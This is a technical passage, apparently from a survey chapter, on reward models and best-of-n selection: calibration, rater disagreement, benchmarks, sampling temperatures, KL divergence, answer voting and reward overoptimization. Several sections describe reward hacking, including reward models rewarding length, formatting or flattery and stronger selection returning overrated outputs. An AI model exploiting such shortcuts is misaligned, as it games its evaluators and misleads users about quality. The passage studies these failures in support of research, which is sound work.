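Measured calibration also depends on which answer is treated as correct. If ten raters judge a pair and a developer keeps only the majority verdict, a seven-to-three split looks the same as a unanimous vote. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites Baan and colleagues' argument that calibration error has no clear meaning when raters truly disagree, because there is no single correct label. The paper keeps the measure but compares predictions with labels drawn at random from all the raters, which is closer to what an individual user would experience.

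*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) extends the test to whole rankings and to the top few places. This matters when a system uses scores as K-way shares, because a test on pairs alone can miss errors in those shares. With mirrored Gumbel noise, for example, the scores predict every pairwise win rate correctly but give C too large a K-way share.

The simplest repair is to divide every score by a constant. If a reward model scores A, B and C at 10, 5 and 0 but A beats B in only 73 percent of new comparisons, dividing by 5 restores 2, 1 and 0. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) shows that rescaling a judge's log-odds rescales the fitted Bradley-Terry scores by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. The best constant depended on which quality the judges were assessing. Judges from the Qwen2.5 family ranked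 texts more accurately than the others but were also more overconfident, so accurate ranking does not imply that a judge is well calibrated.

Isotonic regression is more flexible because it doesn't assume a particular curve. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes it for models that score the steps of a solution, where it fits a non-decreasing step function from raw scores to observed success rates. Applied to score gaps, it could correct a model that is overconfident only about large gaps. But the corrected win rates may no longer follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose A scores 1 point above B, B scores 1 point above C, and the corrected win rates are 73 percent for a gap of 1 and 80 percent for a gap of 2. Under Bradley-Terry, multiplying the odds of A over B by those of B over C gives A an 88 percent chance of beating C, so no scores for A, B and C can reproduce all the corrected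 rates.

Both repairs need new comparisons that did not enter the training. They also assume that future prompts resemble the ones in that sample.

### Errors in the verdicts

Disagreement between raters limits how accurate a reward model can appear. If a proportion p of raters prefers the first response, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 - p)². In Mechanical Turk tests by Shah and colleagues, workers comparing search results agreed 69 percent of the time. At that rate, even a model that always predicted the more popular answer could match at most 81 percent of individual judgments. Workers comparing taglines agreed 56 percent of the time, which puts the limit at 67 percent. A reward model with 70 percent accuracy on human preferences may therefore be poor at one task and close to the limit at another.

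Random mistakes in the verdicts shrink the gaps between scores but keep the responses in the same order. If one verdict in ten is reversed at random, the win rate of A over B falls from 73 to 68 percent, and the fitted gap falls from 1 to 0.78. The gap between A and C falls from 2 to 1.42. No gap can then exceed 2.2, because even the best response would lose a tenth of its comparisons. More data makes the order more certain but does not restore the gaps.

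Sun and colleagues describe their simulated error rates of 5 to 38 percent as realistic for human annotation. In their simulation, mistakes were more common when the scores were close. Real raters can also make mistakes that consistently favor one kind of output, and a reward model learns those mistakes as if they were preferences.

### Learned shortcuts

Suppose raters pick the longer response 65 percent of the time, mostly because longer responses contain more useful information. A reward model could reach 65 percent accuracy using length alone, scoring the longer response 0.62 points higher. The loss does not distinguish between this shortcut and a judgment of the information itself. The mistake becomes visible only when longer responses are not better, for example when a language model pads its answers.

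Formatting and flattery can work the same way. If careful answers in the training data tend to have headings and bullet points, the network may reward those features in careless answers too. If raters favour answers that agree with them, it may learn to score agreement above accuracy.

Lambert lists length bias among the unexpected problems of RLHF. Length can also distort measured results. In Tang and Feng's experiments, nearly all of one gain on AlpacaEval disappeared after a correction for length.

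Reward models can also learn the shortcut of scoring a response while largely ignoring the prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so a model can often predict the winner from general signs of quality, such as fluent writing. Two of the six parts of RewardBench 2 test whether reward models avoid this shortcut.

1. In the Focus part, Malik and colleagues used a language model to alter each prompt slightly, which produced answers that were off topic or otherwise unsuited to the original. The reward model had to find the one proper answer among three of these. The best model succeeded 98 percent of the time.
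2. In the part on precise instructions, each prompt included a condition such as "Answer without the letter u", and only one of four responses met it. The best model succeeded 66 percent of the time. Of the 21 leading models listed, 14 scored below 50 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

Leading reward models therefore seem to detect off-topic answers but often fail to detect when an answer misses a specific requirement. Some of those failures may come from difficulty checking letters or counting words rather than from failing to use the prompt.

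A developer can measure a shortcut directly by changing one property of a response and scoring it again. Adding a sentence that conveys nothing tests whether length alone raises the score, and turning paragraphs into bullet points tests whether formatting does. For flattery, the developer can reverse the user's opinion in the prompt and check whether the preferred answer changes with it.

### Testing reward models

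Early benchmarks such as the first RewardBench test reward models on pairs of responses. Selecting from a larger set is harder because the best response has to beat every other candidate. A model that is right on 90 percent of pairs would put the correct response above three wrong ones only 73 percent of the time if its errors were independent.

Most of the 1,865 items in RewardBench 2 have four responses per prompt. About 70 percent of the prompts are questions that people had asked chatbots and no earlier benchmark had used. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the first RewardBench. The table shows some of the results published in 2025. In it, judges are language models that evaluate responses in words, and scorers are reward models that output a number.

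| Model | Type | Average | Factual accuracy | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scorer | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
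| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scorer | 76.1 | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 86.5 | 88.3 |

The average also includes a part on safety. The Ties part uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every correct answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. If "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.2 and a wrong answer 1.9, the order is right, but the gap between the two correct answers is 0.8, while "green" beats the wrong answer by only 0.3. Best-of-n would still return a correct answer, but K-way shares would favour "red" over "green" even though both are correct.

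### Whether benchmarks predict results in use

Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, covering mathematics, code, factual questions and instructions. The average quality of the chosen responses correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2. All the responses came from one small language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The reward models also ranged from weak to strong, which tends to raise a correlation, so the result is better evidence that the benchmark separates good reward models from bad ones than that it can rank the top few.

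*RM-Bench* (2024) found a similar relationship for an earlier benchmark. Reward models that scored higher on that benchmark were better at choosing among another small model's solutions to programming and mathematics problems.

Benchmark scores predicted training results much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. Low scores were somewhat predictive of poor results, but reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 led to similar improvements. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, because they had started from a different language model than the one being trained. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the method behind a successful reward model instead of simply reusing the model for PPO.

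Individual tastes are harder to predict. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of a particular user. The Spearman correlation between its ranking of reward models and their ranking by performance in use was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. Two older data sets adapted for the same purpose reached at most 0.14. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, the new benchmark scored 0.92 for best-of-n, and the others scored 0.66 and 0.70. The reported Spearman values are all multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the rankings covered only six reward models. With so few, the differences between the benchmarks could easily be due to chance.

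### Scorers and reasoning judges

A judge model can reason about a response before giving a verdict, while a Bradley-Terry reward model scores it in a single pass. In the RewardBench 2 results, a reward model with only 8 billion parameters had the highest average. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 points higher than that model on mathematics and 18 points lower on Focus. The procedure favored judges, since Malik and colleagues had them both grade each response separately and pick one of four, then reported the better result.

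*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* includes a closer comparison, using DeepSeek's results for a Bradley-Terry scorer and a reasoning judge with 27 billion parameters each. PPE and RMB are other reward-model benchmarks, and PPE has separate parts for human preferences and correct answers.

| Benchmark | Bradley-Terry scorer | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.9 |
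| PPE, human preferences | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| PPE, correct answers | 66.7 | 59.8 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 |

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also gives an average without RewardBench, because some training data overlap with that benchmark. On this average, the scorer (64.3) and the judge (64.5) are almost equal, so the choice of benchmark matters more here than the type of model.

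A judge may still take shortcuts when it writes out its reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' critiques of responses with critiques written by people. Flawed critiques accompanied 26 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44 percent of those from a smaller judge trained to reason. Some of these critiques were wrong, and others focused on a trivial fault and missed the main one.

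Gemini 2.5 Pro also decided whether the critiques matched, and it was right about 92 percent of the time in a check on 49 examples. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the explanation is plausible, because a verdict between two responses has only two possible values and a judge can often be right for the wrong reason. In mathematics, where there are many possible wrong answers, the same study rarely found a correct answer with invalid reasoning. When the researchers also rewarded judges in training for matching the human critiques, their verdicts became more accurate.

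Lambert's September 2026 edition still describes judge models as generally behind dedicated reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Most of the figures above come from language models released in 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so current judges could compare differently. Scorers still need less compute when there are many candidates, because a judge has to write out its reasoning for each decision.

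### Developers that report using the loss

OpenAI used Bradley-Terry training for InstructGPT's reward models, and Meta used it for Llama 2's. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists several later families that use the loss, including Skywork-Reward, InternLM2-reward and HelpSteer2-Preference, all from 2024. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released RewardBench 2 along with Bradley-Terry reward models it had trained, including the 70-billion-parameter scorer in the table above.

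Most of these developers publish their models or methods. Their reports show that the loss was still in regular use through 2025, but they are weak evidence about the reward models behind the leading closed systems of 2026.

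## Selecting one output from the scores

Once every candidate has a score, best-of-n selects one in three steps.

1. Sample n candidates independently from the reference model.
2. Score each one with the reward model.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score.

Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, replaced the last step with a random draw. Soft best-of-n returns candidate i with probability

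exp(r_i / t) / (sum of exp(r_j / t) over the n candidates)

The temperature t controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. Some later papers use 1/t instead, so a larger value can mean either more or less randomness, depending on the paper.

In the running example, the scores are 2, 1 and 0. The expected score is the average score of the returned candidate. The last column is the chance that the system returns the candidate a rater would have picked from the three, if the K-way rule describes raters correctly.

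| Temperature | A | B | C | Expected score | Matches a rater's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (best-of-n) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 1.85 | 61% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 1.58 | 51% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 1.32 | 43% |
| Very large | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 | 33% |

### Drawing by weight or taking the top score

At a temperature of 1, the weights are the K-way shares, so the system returns each answer as often as the model predicts raters would pick it. A program can make the same draw by adding independent Gumbel noise to each score and returning the answer with the highest total, which simulates one rater's choice.

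When the scores are right, taking the top score is better on both measures in the table than simulating a rater by drawing from the K-way shares. Always returning A gives 67 percent of raters their favourite. A random draw does so only 51 percent of the time, because it has to match the user's taste. Drawing by the shares does produce more variety, which may matter when a user asks for the same thing repeatedly.

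Drawing by weight can also hedge against errors in the scores. Suppose the reward model gave A a score of 2 because of its neat headings, but A's true score is 0. Best-of-n then always returns an answer with a true score of 0, while a draw at temperature 1 has an expected true score of 0.24 because it sometimes returns B. If A's true score is -3, the expected true score is -3 for best-of-n and -1.75 for the draw.

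The random draw limits the damage from a bad top score, but it lowers the average by 0.42 points whenever the scores are right. In this example, it raises the average only if A's true score is below 0.73, the weighted average of the other two. A developer who knew this would do better still by returning B. A random draw can never have a higher expected quality than the best candidate in the set, so it is useful only when the developer suspects that some top scores are unreliable but doesn't know which ones.

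That situation is common with learned reward models. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found in theory and experiments that soft best-of-n helps most when the reward model is poor. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found a similar pattern in a simplified mathematical model, where the error with 50 candidates and a misspecified reward was lowest at an intermediate temperature.

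### The scale of the scores

Multiplying every score by a positive number doesn't change which candidate ranks first, but it does change the selection probabilities, because doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the temperature. If a reward model has stretched the example's scores to 10, 5 and 0, sampling at temperature 1 selects A 99.3 percent of the time, so it barely hedges between the candidates. Raising the temperature to 5 restores the original probabilities.

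The scale of a reward model's scores depends partly on how long it was trained, so a temperature that suits one reward model may not suit another. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) shows that, in a simple case with two possible answers, choosing the higher-scoring answer is equally accurate at any scale, but drawing an answer at random with probabilities set by the scores reaches that accuracy only as the scores grow without limit.

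The scale of the scores can also vary between prompts. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (Kobayashi, 2026) addresses this problem in robot control, where the size of the scores depends on the robot's situation, by dividing each set of scores by its average. This method requires positive scores, and its result depends on where zero is, so it would be arbitrary for Bradley-Terry scores, which have no fixed zero. Dividing by the standard deviation of the candidates' scores gives a result that doesn't depend on where zero is, but it inflates trivial differences when the candidates are nearly equal.

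Another option is to replace each score with its percentile among many outputs of the reference model, as *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) does. An output that scores higher than 90 percent of the others gets 0.9 under any reward model that ranks them the same way. This gives the temperature a consistent meaning across reward models, but the percentiles no longer show whether the best output is slightly or much better than the next.

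### How far best-of-n moves from the reference model

Selection makes some outputs more likely and others less likely than under the reference model. KL divergence measures the size of this change. For each output, we take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after selection to its probability before, and average over the outputs that the system returns. The result is zero if selection leaves every probability the same.

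Researchers usually want a small divergence because it suggests that the system has kept the reference model's other abilities. But it is an imperfect indicator. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) found large differences in response length between trained models that their estimated KL divergence did not reflect.

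For best-of-n, we can calculate the divergence without knowing anything about the language model or the reward model, as long as no two outputs have the same score and each output is very unlikely.

1. Let u be the percentile of an output's score, from 0 to 1. For outputs of the reference model, u is equally likely to take any value in this range.
2. The best of n candidates has a percentile below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n. The derivative, n u^(n-1), is the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of an output at percentile u.
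3. The KL divergence is the average of log(n u^(n-1)), or log n + (n-1) log u, over the selected outputs.
4. The average of log u over those outputs is the integral of n u^(n-1) log u from 0 to 1, which equals -1/n.

Substituting this average gives

KL divergence of best-of-n = log n - (n-1)/n

The same reasoning gives the win rate of best-of-n against a single new output from the reference model. Each of the n + 1 samples is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new output wins with probability 1/(n + 1) and best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). A win here means a higher score from the reward model, and raters would prefer the best-of-n output less often than this.

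| n | KL divergence | Win rate against one sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is not exact because a language model has a finite number of possible outputs and can produce the same one twice. In their example, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and the reward model prefers 1, so best-of-n returns 0 only if all n samples are 0. At n = 4, the KL divergence of best-of-n is 0.46, while the formula gives 0.64. The formula's value keeps growing with n, but the actual divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69.

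The bound is close to the exact value when candidates rarely repeat. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n-1)δ. With 16 candidates, the bound is accurate to within 0.01 if every output has a probability below about 1 in 48,000. Most answers of a few sentences probably satisfy this condition, but one-word answers and multiple-choice letters do not. For these, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that uses the reference model's probability for the returned output.

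The formula treats two paraphrases as different outputs. Grouping outputs by idea cannot increase the divergence, so a high value may partly reflect a preference for certain wordings.

### The tilted distribution

Best-of-n is one of many ways to trade a higher score for a larger KL divergence. The best possible trade comes from multiplying the reference model's probability for each output by exp(r/t) and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. With p(y) for the reference model's probability of output y, the new probability is

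q*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/t) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y) exp(r(y)/t) over all possible outputs. Researchers call q* the exponentially tilted distribution. Standard RLHF with a KL penalty aims for the same distribution through training. To see why no other distribution does better, let q be the distribution of outputs under any selection rule.

1. Rearranging the definition gives r(y) = t log Z + t log(q*(y)/p(y)).
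2. Averaging over the outputs of q gives its expected score, t log Z + t KL(q, p) - t KL(q, q*), where KL(q, p) is the divergence of q from p.
3. The term t log Z is the same for every rule, and t KL(q, p) is the same for all rules that move equally far from the reference model. The last term lowers the score unless q equals q*, because a KL divergence is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise.

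The difference can be large, as in Verdun and colleagues' example of a model with three possible outputs, two common with low scores and one rare with a high score. The table compares best-of-4 with the tilted distribution that has the same KL divergence of 0.42.

| Output | Score | Reference model | Best-of-4 | Tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.016 | 75% | 32% | 47% |
| Less common | 0.164 | 20% | 50% | 19% |
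| Rare | 0.820 | 5% | 19% | 34% |
| Expected score | – | 0.086 | 0.239 | 0.318 |

Best-of-4 moves much of the probability from the most common output to the next most common, whose score is only slightly higher, because it uses only the order of the scores. The tilted distribution also uses their sizes, so it gives more of the probability to the rare output.

Scores that vary smoothly leave less room for improvement. If they follow a normal distribution, tilting shifts the distribution upwards without changing its shape, and a shift of d standard deviations has a KL divergence of d²/2. The largest possible gain at a given divergence, in standard deviations, is therefore the square root of twice that divergence.

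| n | Gain from best-of-n, in standard deviations | Best possible gain at the same KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.52 |

Best-of-n is even closer to the optimum when the aim is a high win rate, because a win depends only on which score is higher. Gui and colleagues show that the optimal rule tilts by percentile instead of raw score, and that best-of-n's win rate is always less than one percentage point below that rule's. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7 percent of the time and the optimal rule wins 67.6 percent.

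### How closely sampling can approach it

A system can't usually sample from the tilted distribution directly, because calculating Z requires the score of every possible output. Even choosing the next token would require summing over every way the answer could continue. Soft best-of-n approximates the distribution with n samples.

Suppose the language model can produce only A, B and C, each with probability one third. The tilted distribution at temperature 1 then has the same shares as before, 67, 24 and 9 percent. Soft best-of-3 at the same temperature returns A only 53 percent of the time, B 31 percent and C 15 percent. Three independent samples contain no A 30 percent of the time, and soft best-of-3 cannot return A in those cases. The first table in this section assumed a candidate set with one copy of each answer.

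Verdun and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the tilted distribution and soft best-of-n shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that no faster rate is possible in general. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most sinh(1/(2t))² / n, where sinh(x) is (exp(x) - exp(-x))/2. With 16 candidates, this bound is 0.02 at temperature 1 and 0.09 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0.1, the bound doesn't fall to 1 until there are about 5,500 candidates. At low temperatures, the tilted distribution puts most of its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, which a small sample is unlikely to contain.

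*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the distribution of best-of-n outputs approaches the tilted distribution as outputs get longer and n grows exponentially with their length. The three-output example shows that the two distributions need not be close when n is small.

Khalaf and colleagues proposed Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. The best of n candidates falls below percentile u with probability u^n, and averaging this over the random n gives u exp(μ(u - 1)). The Poisson distribution is useful because this average contains an exponential of the percentile, which is almost exactly what tilting by percentile requires. At the same expected percentile, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson exceeds the optimum by less than 0.007.

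With an average of four candidates (μ = 3), Best-of-Poisson has an expected percentile of 0.77 and a KL divergence of 0.49, about 0.001 above the optimum. Ordinary best-of-4 has an expected percentile of 0.80, and its KL divergence is only 0.02 above its own optimum, so the practical improvement is small. A clearer advantage is that μ can take any value, while n must be a whole number. However, at μ = 3, 5 percent of requests get only one candidate, so no selection takes place.

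Best-of-Poisson also uses only the order of the scores, so it is near-optimal in terms of percentiles. Soft best-of-n is the only one of the three rules that uses the size of the gaps between scores. It needs more tuning because a developer has to choose both n and t. It also needs scores whose gaps are meaningful.

### What selection gains in practice

The formulas describe gains in the reward model's own score. Gains in real quality depend on the language model, the reward model and the task. In Guan and Du's chess tests, for example, selection helped GPT-5.2 much more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose single answers were already legal moves nearly every time.

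*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) measured best-of-n accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, averaged over five values of n from 8 to 128. Four ways of training the reward model gave averages between 72.1 and 74.4 percent across six language models. With a single reward model, accuracy ranged from 60.6 to 83.5 percent depending on which language model wrote the solutions. Accuracy therefore varied about ten times as much with the source of the candidates as with the choice of reward model, although some of that range arises because the study deliberately mixed weak and strong language models.

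A better reward model can still add a few points. *C2* (2026) compared a judge that uses written rubrics with a reasoning judge that doesn't, both choosing among answers from Qwen3-8B. With 16 candidates, the rubrics added 3.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 2.4 points on MATH500.

An imperfect reward model can leave the result uncertain even with many candidates. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) describes one mathematics question that Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 30 percent of the time. Best-of-n did better, but stayed below 80 percent however many candidates it used. On about 175 of 500 such questions, best-of-64 had between a 10 and a 90 percent chance of being right, so repeating the procedure could easily change the answer.

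### Voting over final answers

When each candidate ends in a short answer, such as a number, a system can combine the candidates instead of relying on one. Majority voting returns the most common final answer without using any scores. Score-weighted voting adds up the scores of the candidates that reach each answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

Suppose three solutions give the answer 12 and each scores 1, while a fourth gives 15 and scores 2. Best-of-n returns 15. Majority voting returns 12, and so does score-weighted voting, with totals of 3 and 2. But Bradley-Terry scores are defined only up to an added constant. If we subtract 1 from every score, the totals become 0 and 1, and score-weighted voting returns 15.

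Adding up strengths instead of scores avoids this problem, because moving the zero multiplies every strength by the same factor. With the scores as given, the answer 12 has a total strength of 8.15 and 15 has 7.39, and 12 stays ahead wherever the zero is. Each total is proportional to the chance that soft best-of-n at temperature 1 would return that answer, so this vote selects the answer that method is most likely to return.

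Rakhsha and colleagues apply the same idea to best-of-n. Their method, Majority-of-the-Bests, forms thousands of small random subsets of the candidates, finds the highest-scoring candidate in each and returns the most frequent answer among the winners. The subsets have to be much smaller than the full set. If they were as large as the full set and drawn with replacement, the top candidate would appear in 63 percent of them and win each of those, so the method would always return the same answer as best-of-n.

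The table gives their accuracy with 128 candidates from Qwen2.5-3B and a reward model with 3 billion parameters.

| Method | MATH500 | MMLU-Pro, mathematics | MMLU-Pro, chemistry | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 63.95% | 66.10% | 49.00% | 80.95% | 77.70% |
| Majority voting | 66.40% | 65.60% | 52.50% | 80.40% | 76.20% |
| Score-weighted voting | 67.45% | 64.35% | 53.10% | 81.25% | 54.90% |
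| Majority-of-the-Bests | 69.95% | 69.30% | 56.45% | 82.85% | 77.40% |

Majority voting matched or beat best-of-n on several benchmarks despite using no reward model. With Llama 3.1 8B and a different reward model, it led by 9 points on MATH500. Score-weighted voting was usually a little better than plain voting but fell by more than 20 points on CommonsenseQA. A poorly placed zero on the score scale could explain the drop, since extra votes lower an answer's total when scores are negative, but the published results don't show the cause. Majority-of-the-Bests improved on best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, language model and reward model. Its extra computation is negligible compared with generating 128 answers.

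Voting, however, relies on the correct answer being common. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that both plain and score-weighted voting can keep failing as n grows, even if every score is exact. If 60 percent of samples give one wrong answer and 5 percent give the right one, the wrong answer gets 12 times as many votes, and the score weights may not make up the difference. Best-of-n with exact scores would succeed as soon as one correct answer appeared. The better method therefore depends on whether the language model's most common answer or the reward model's highest-scoring answer is more likely to be correct.

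The weights can also come from a source other than a reward model. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) regenerates part of each solution and gives its answer full weight if the same answer comes up again, and a half, a quarter or an eighth otherwise. Because regenerating uses extra tokens, the study compares voting methods at equal token budgets instead of equal numbers of candidates.

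None of these methods works directly for open-ended text, such as a letter of condolence, because it has no final answer to count, so a system has to use scores or comparisons instead.

### What selection costs

The compute needed to generate and score candidates grows in proportion to n, while the gains in win rate shrink. In the earlier table, quadrupling n from 4 to 16 raises the win rate by 14 points, and quadrupling it again to 64 adds about 4. Generating the candidates in parallel saves time but requires more hardware at once. Kobayashi points out that changing n also changes the response time, which can be a problem for a robot, whereas changing the temperature at a fixed n doesn't affect response time.

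*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) compared the computation required for voting and reward-model selection with the language model Comma-7B. The table gives this computation relative to a baseline that checks each token for copying. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and TriviaQA contains factual questions.

| Selection rule | n | Computation | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
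| Reward model, 7.6 billion parameters | 2 | 1.92× | 35.2% | 28.2% |
| Majority voting | 8 | 1.44× | 46.6% | 32.2% |
| Majority voting | 16 | 2.87× | 50.0% | 32.2% |
| Majority voting | 32 | 5.75× | 54.6% | 32.8% |
| Majority voting | 64 | 11.50× | 54.2% | 33.4% |

By these estimates, adding the reward model raised the computation per candidate about fivefold, from 0.18 to 0.96 times the baseline. On GSM8K, voting over 32 answers gained 3.4 times as much as the best result with a reward model, while using 9.4 percent of the computation. On TriviaQA, selecting with the reward model did worse than the baseline at every n of 8 or more.

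Scoring took only 9.3 percent of the measured running time, much less than the reward model's share of the computation. This is probably because a reward model can process a whole answer at once, while a language model has to generate it one token at a time. Removing the scorer would therefore save little time.

Selecting an answer piece by piece can reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose an answer has ten sentences and each is good with probability one half, independently of the others. On average, one complete answer in 1,024 has ten good sentences. Sampling four versions of each sentence and keeping the best gives ten good sentences 52 percent of the time, and generates only as much text as four complete answers. Verdun and colleagues analyse this advantage in a similar model, but stress that real text doesn't satisfy its assumptions. Sentences depend on one another, and a reward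 model trained on complete responses may judge fragments badly.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

A developer can avoid generating n candidates for every request by training the language model to produce the kind of output that best-of-n would select. The sampling then happens mainly during training, and each request needs only one output. Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on outputs selected by best-of-n.

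The simplest method is rejection sampling, which trains the model to reproduce the winning outputs. Gui and colleagues show that with unlimited data this produces exactly the best-of-n distribution. In their experiments, however, it barely improved on the reference model, and they attribute this to inefficient use of data. The method learns only from the winner in each set of n outputs.

Their alternative, BoNBoN, also uses the lowest-scoring output. Best-of-n multiplies an output's probability by n u^(n-1), so we can calculate how much more it should favour the best of n candidates over the worst. On average, the logarithm of the ratio between their two multipliers is

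(n-1) × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(n-1))

This is 5.5 for n = 4 and about 18 for n = 8. BoNBoN trains the model towards this target while also imitating the winners. The value of n determines how far to push the preferred output above the other, whereas a developer has to choose this in methods such as DPO.

Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN with n = 8 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. It achieved a much higher win rate than other training methods that changed response length just as little. The experiment is from 2024, so it doesn't show how well imitation works on current models.

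With n = 8, the trained model saves seven samples per request. Generating eight candidates for each of 50,000 training prompts takes 400,000 samples, so the savings match that number after about 57,000 requests, not counting the compute used for scoring and training. However, the developer has to train the model again to change n or replace the reward model.

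## Why stronger selection can pick worse outputs

An output can get the highest score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Sampling more candidates raises the chance of finding a very good output, but also the chance of finding one that the reward model greatly overrates.

Suppose the true quality of the reference model's outputs follows a standard normal distribution, and each score is the true quality plus an independent standard normal error. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 normal values is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the output selected from 16 has an expected score of 2.50. Quality and error have the same variance, so each accounts for half of the top score on average, and the selected output's expected true quality is only 1.25.

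| n | Expected score | Expected true quality | True quality if scores were exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The scores in this example are correct on average over all outputs, but too high on average for the outputs the system selects. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated the item's value.

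Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors. With V_q for the variance of true quality and V_e for the variance of the error, it is:

expected true quality = average quality + (score - average score) × V_q / (V_q + V_e)

If the error had four times the variance of true quality, the highest-scoring of 16 outputs would have an expected score of 3.95 and an expected true quality of 0.79.

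Shrinking scores toward the average to correct for error can change which candidate ranks first, but only if the errors have different variances. Suppose the average output scores 0 and true quality has a variance of 1. Candidate A scores 2, with an error variance of 4 because it is an unusual answer. Candidate B scores 1, with an error variance of 1. The expected true quality is then 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, so B is the better choice despite its lower score.

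### When quality falls outright

With independent normal errors, the true quality of the selected output rises more slowly than its score as the number of candidates n grows, but it keeps rising. If measurements show true quality falling as n grows, the errors cannot be independent and normal.

One possibility is that very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. With normal errors, a score of 10 most likely comes from a quality of 5 and an error of 5, which is about 70 billion times as likely as an average quality and an error of 10. If the errors instead follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails, the second combination is about 20,000 times as likely as the first. The most extreme scores then belong mostly to ordinary outputs. As n grows, the expected true quality rises at first and then falls back towards the reference model's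 average. Khalaf and colleagues cite work by Kwa and others showing that heavy-tailed errors can also defeat the KL penalty used in RLHF.

Independent errors can't lower the expected quality of the selected output below the average quality of all outputs. That can happen only if the reward model overrates outputs that are worse than average. For example, it might score 999 of every 1,000 outputs exactly but give the remaining one, whose true quality is -2, a score of 10.

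| n | Chance of sampling a bad output with a score of 10 | Expected true quality of best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.7 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.1 |
| 256 | 23% | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 63% | -0.1 |

Selecting from n = 1,000 samples does slightly worse than returning a single sample. An accuracy test on random pairs would barely detect the flaw, since only about one pair in 500 includes an affected output.

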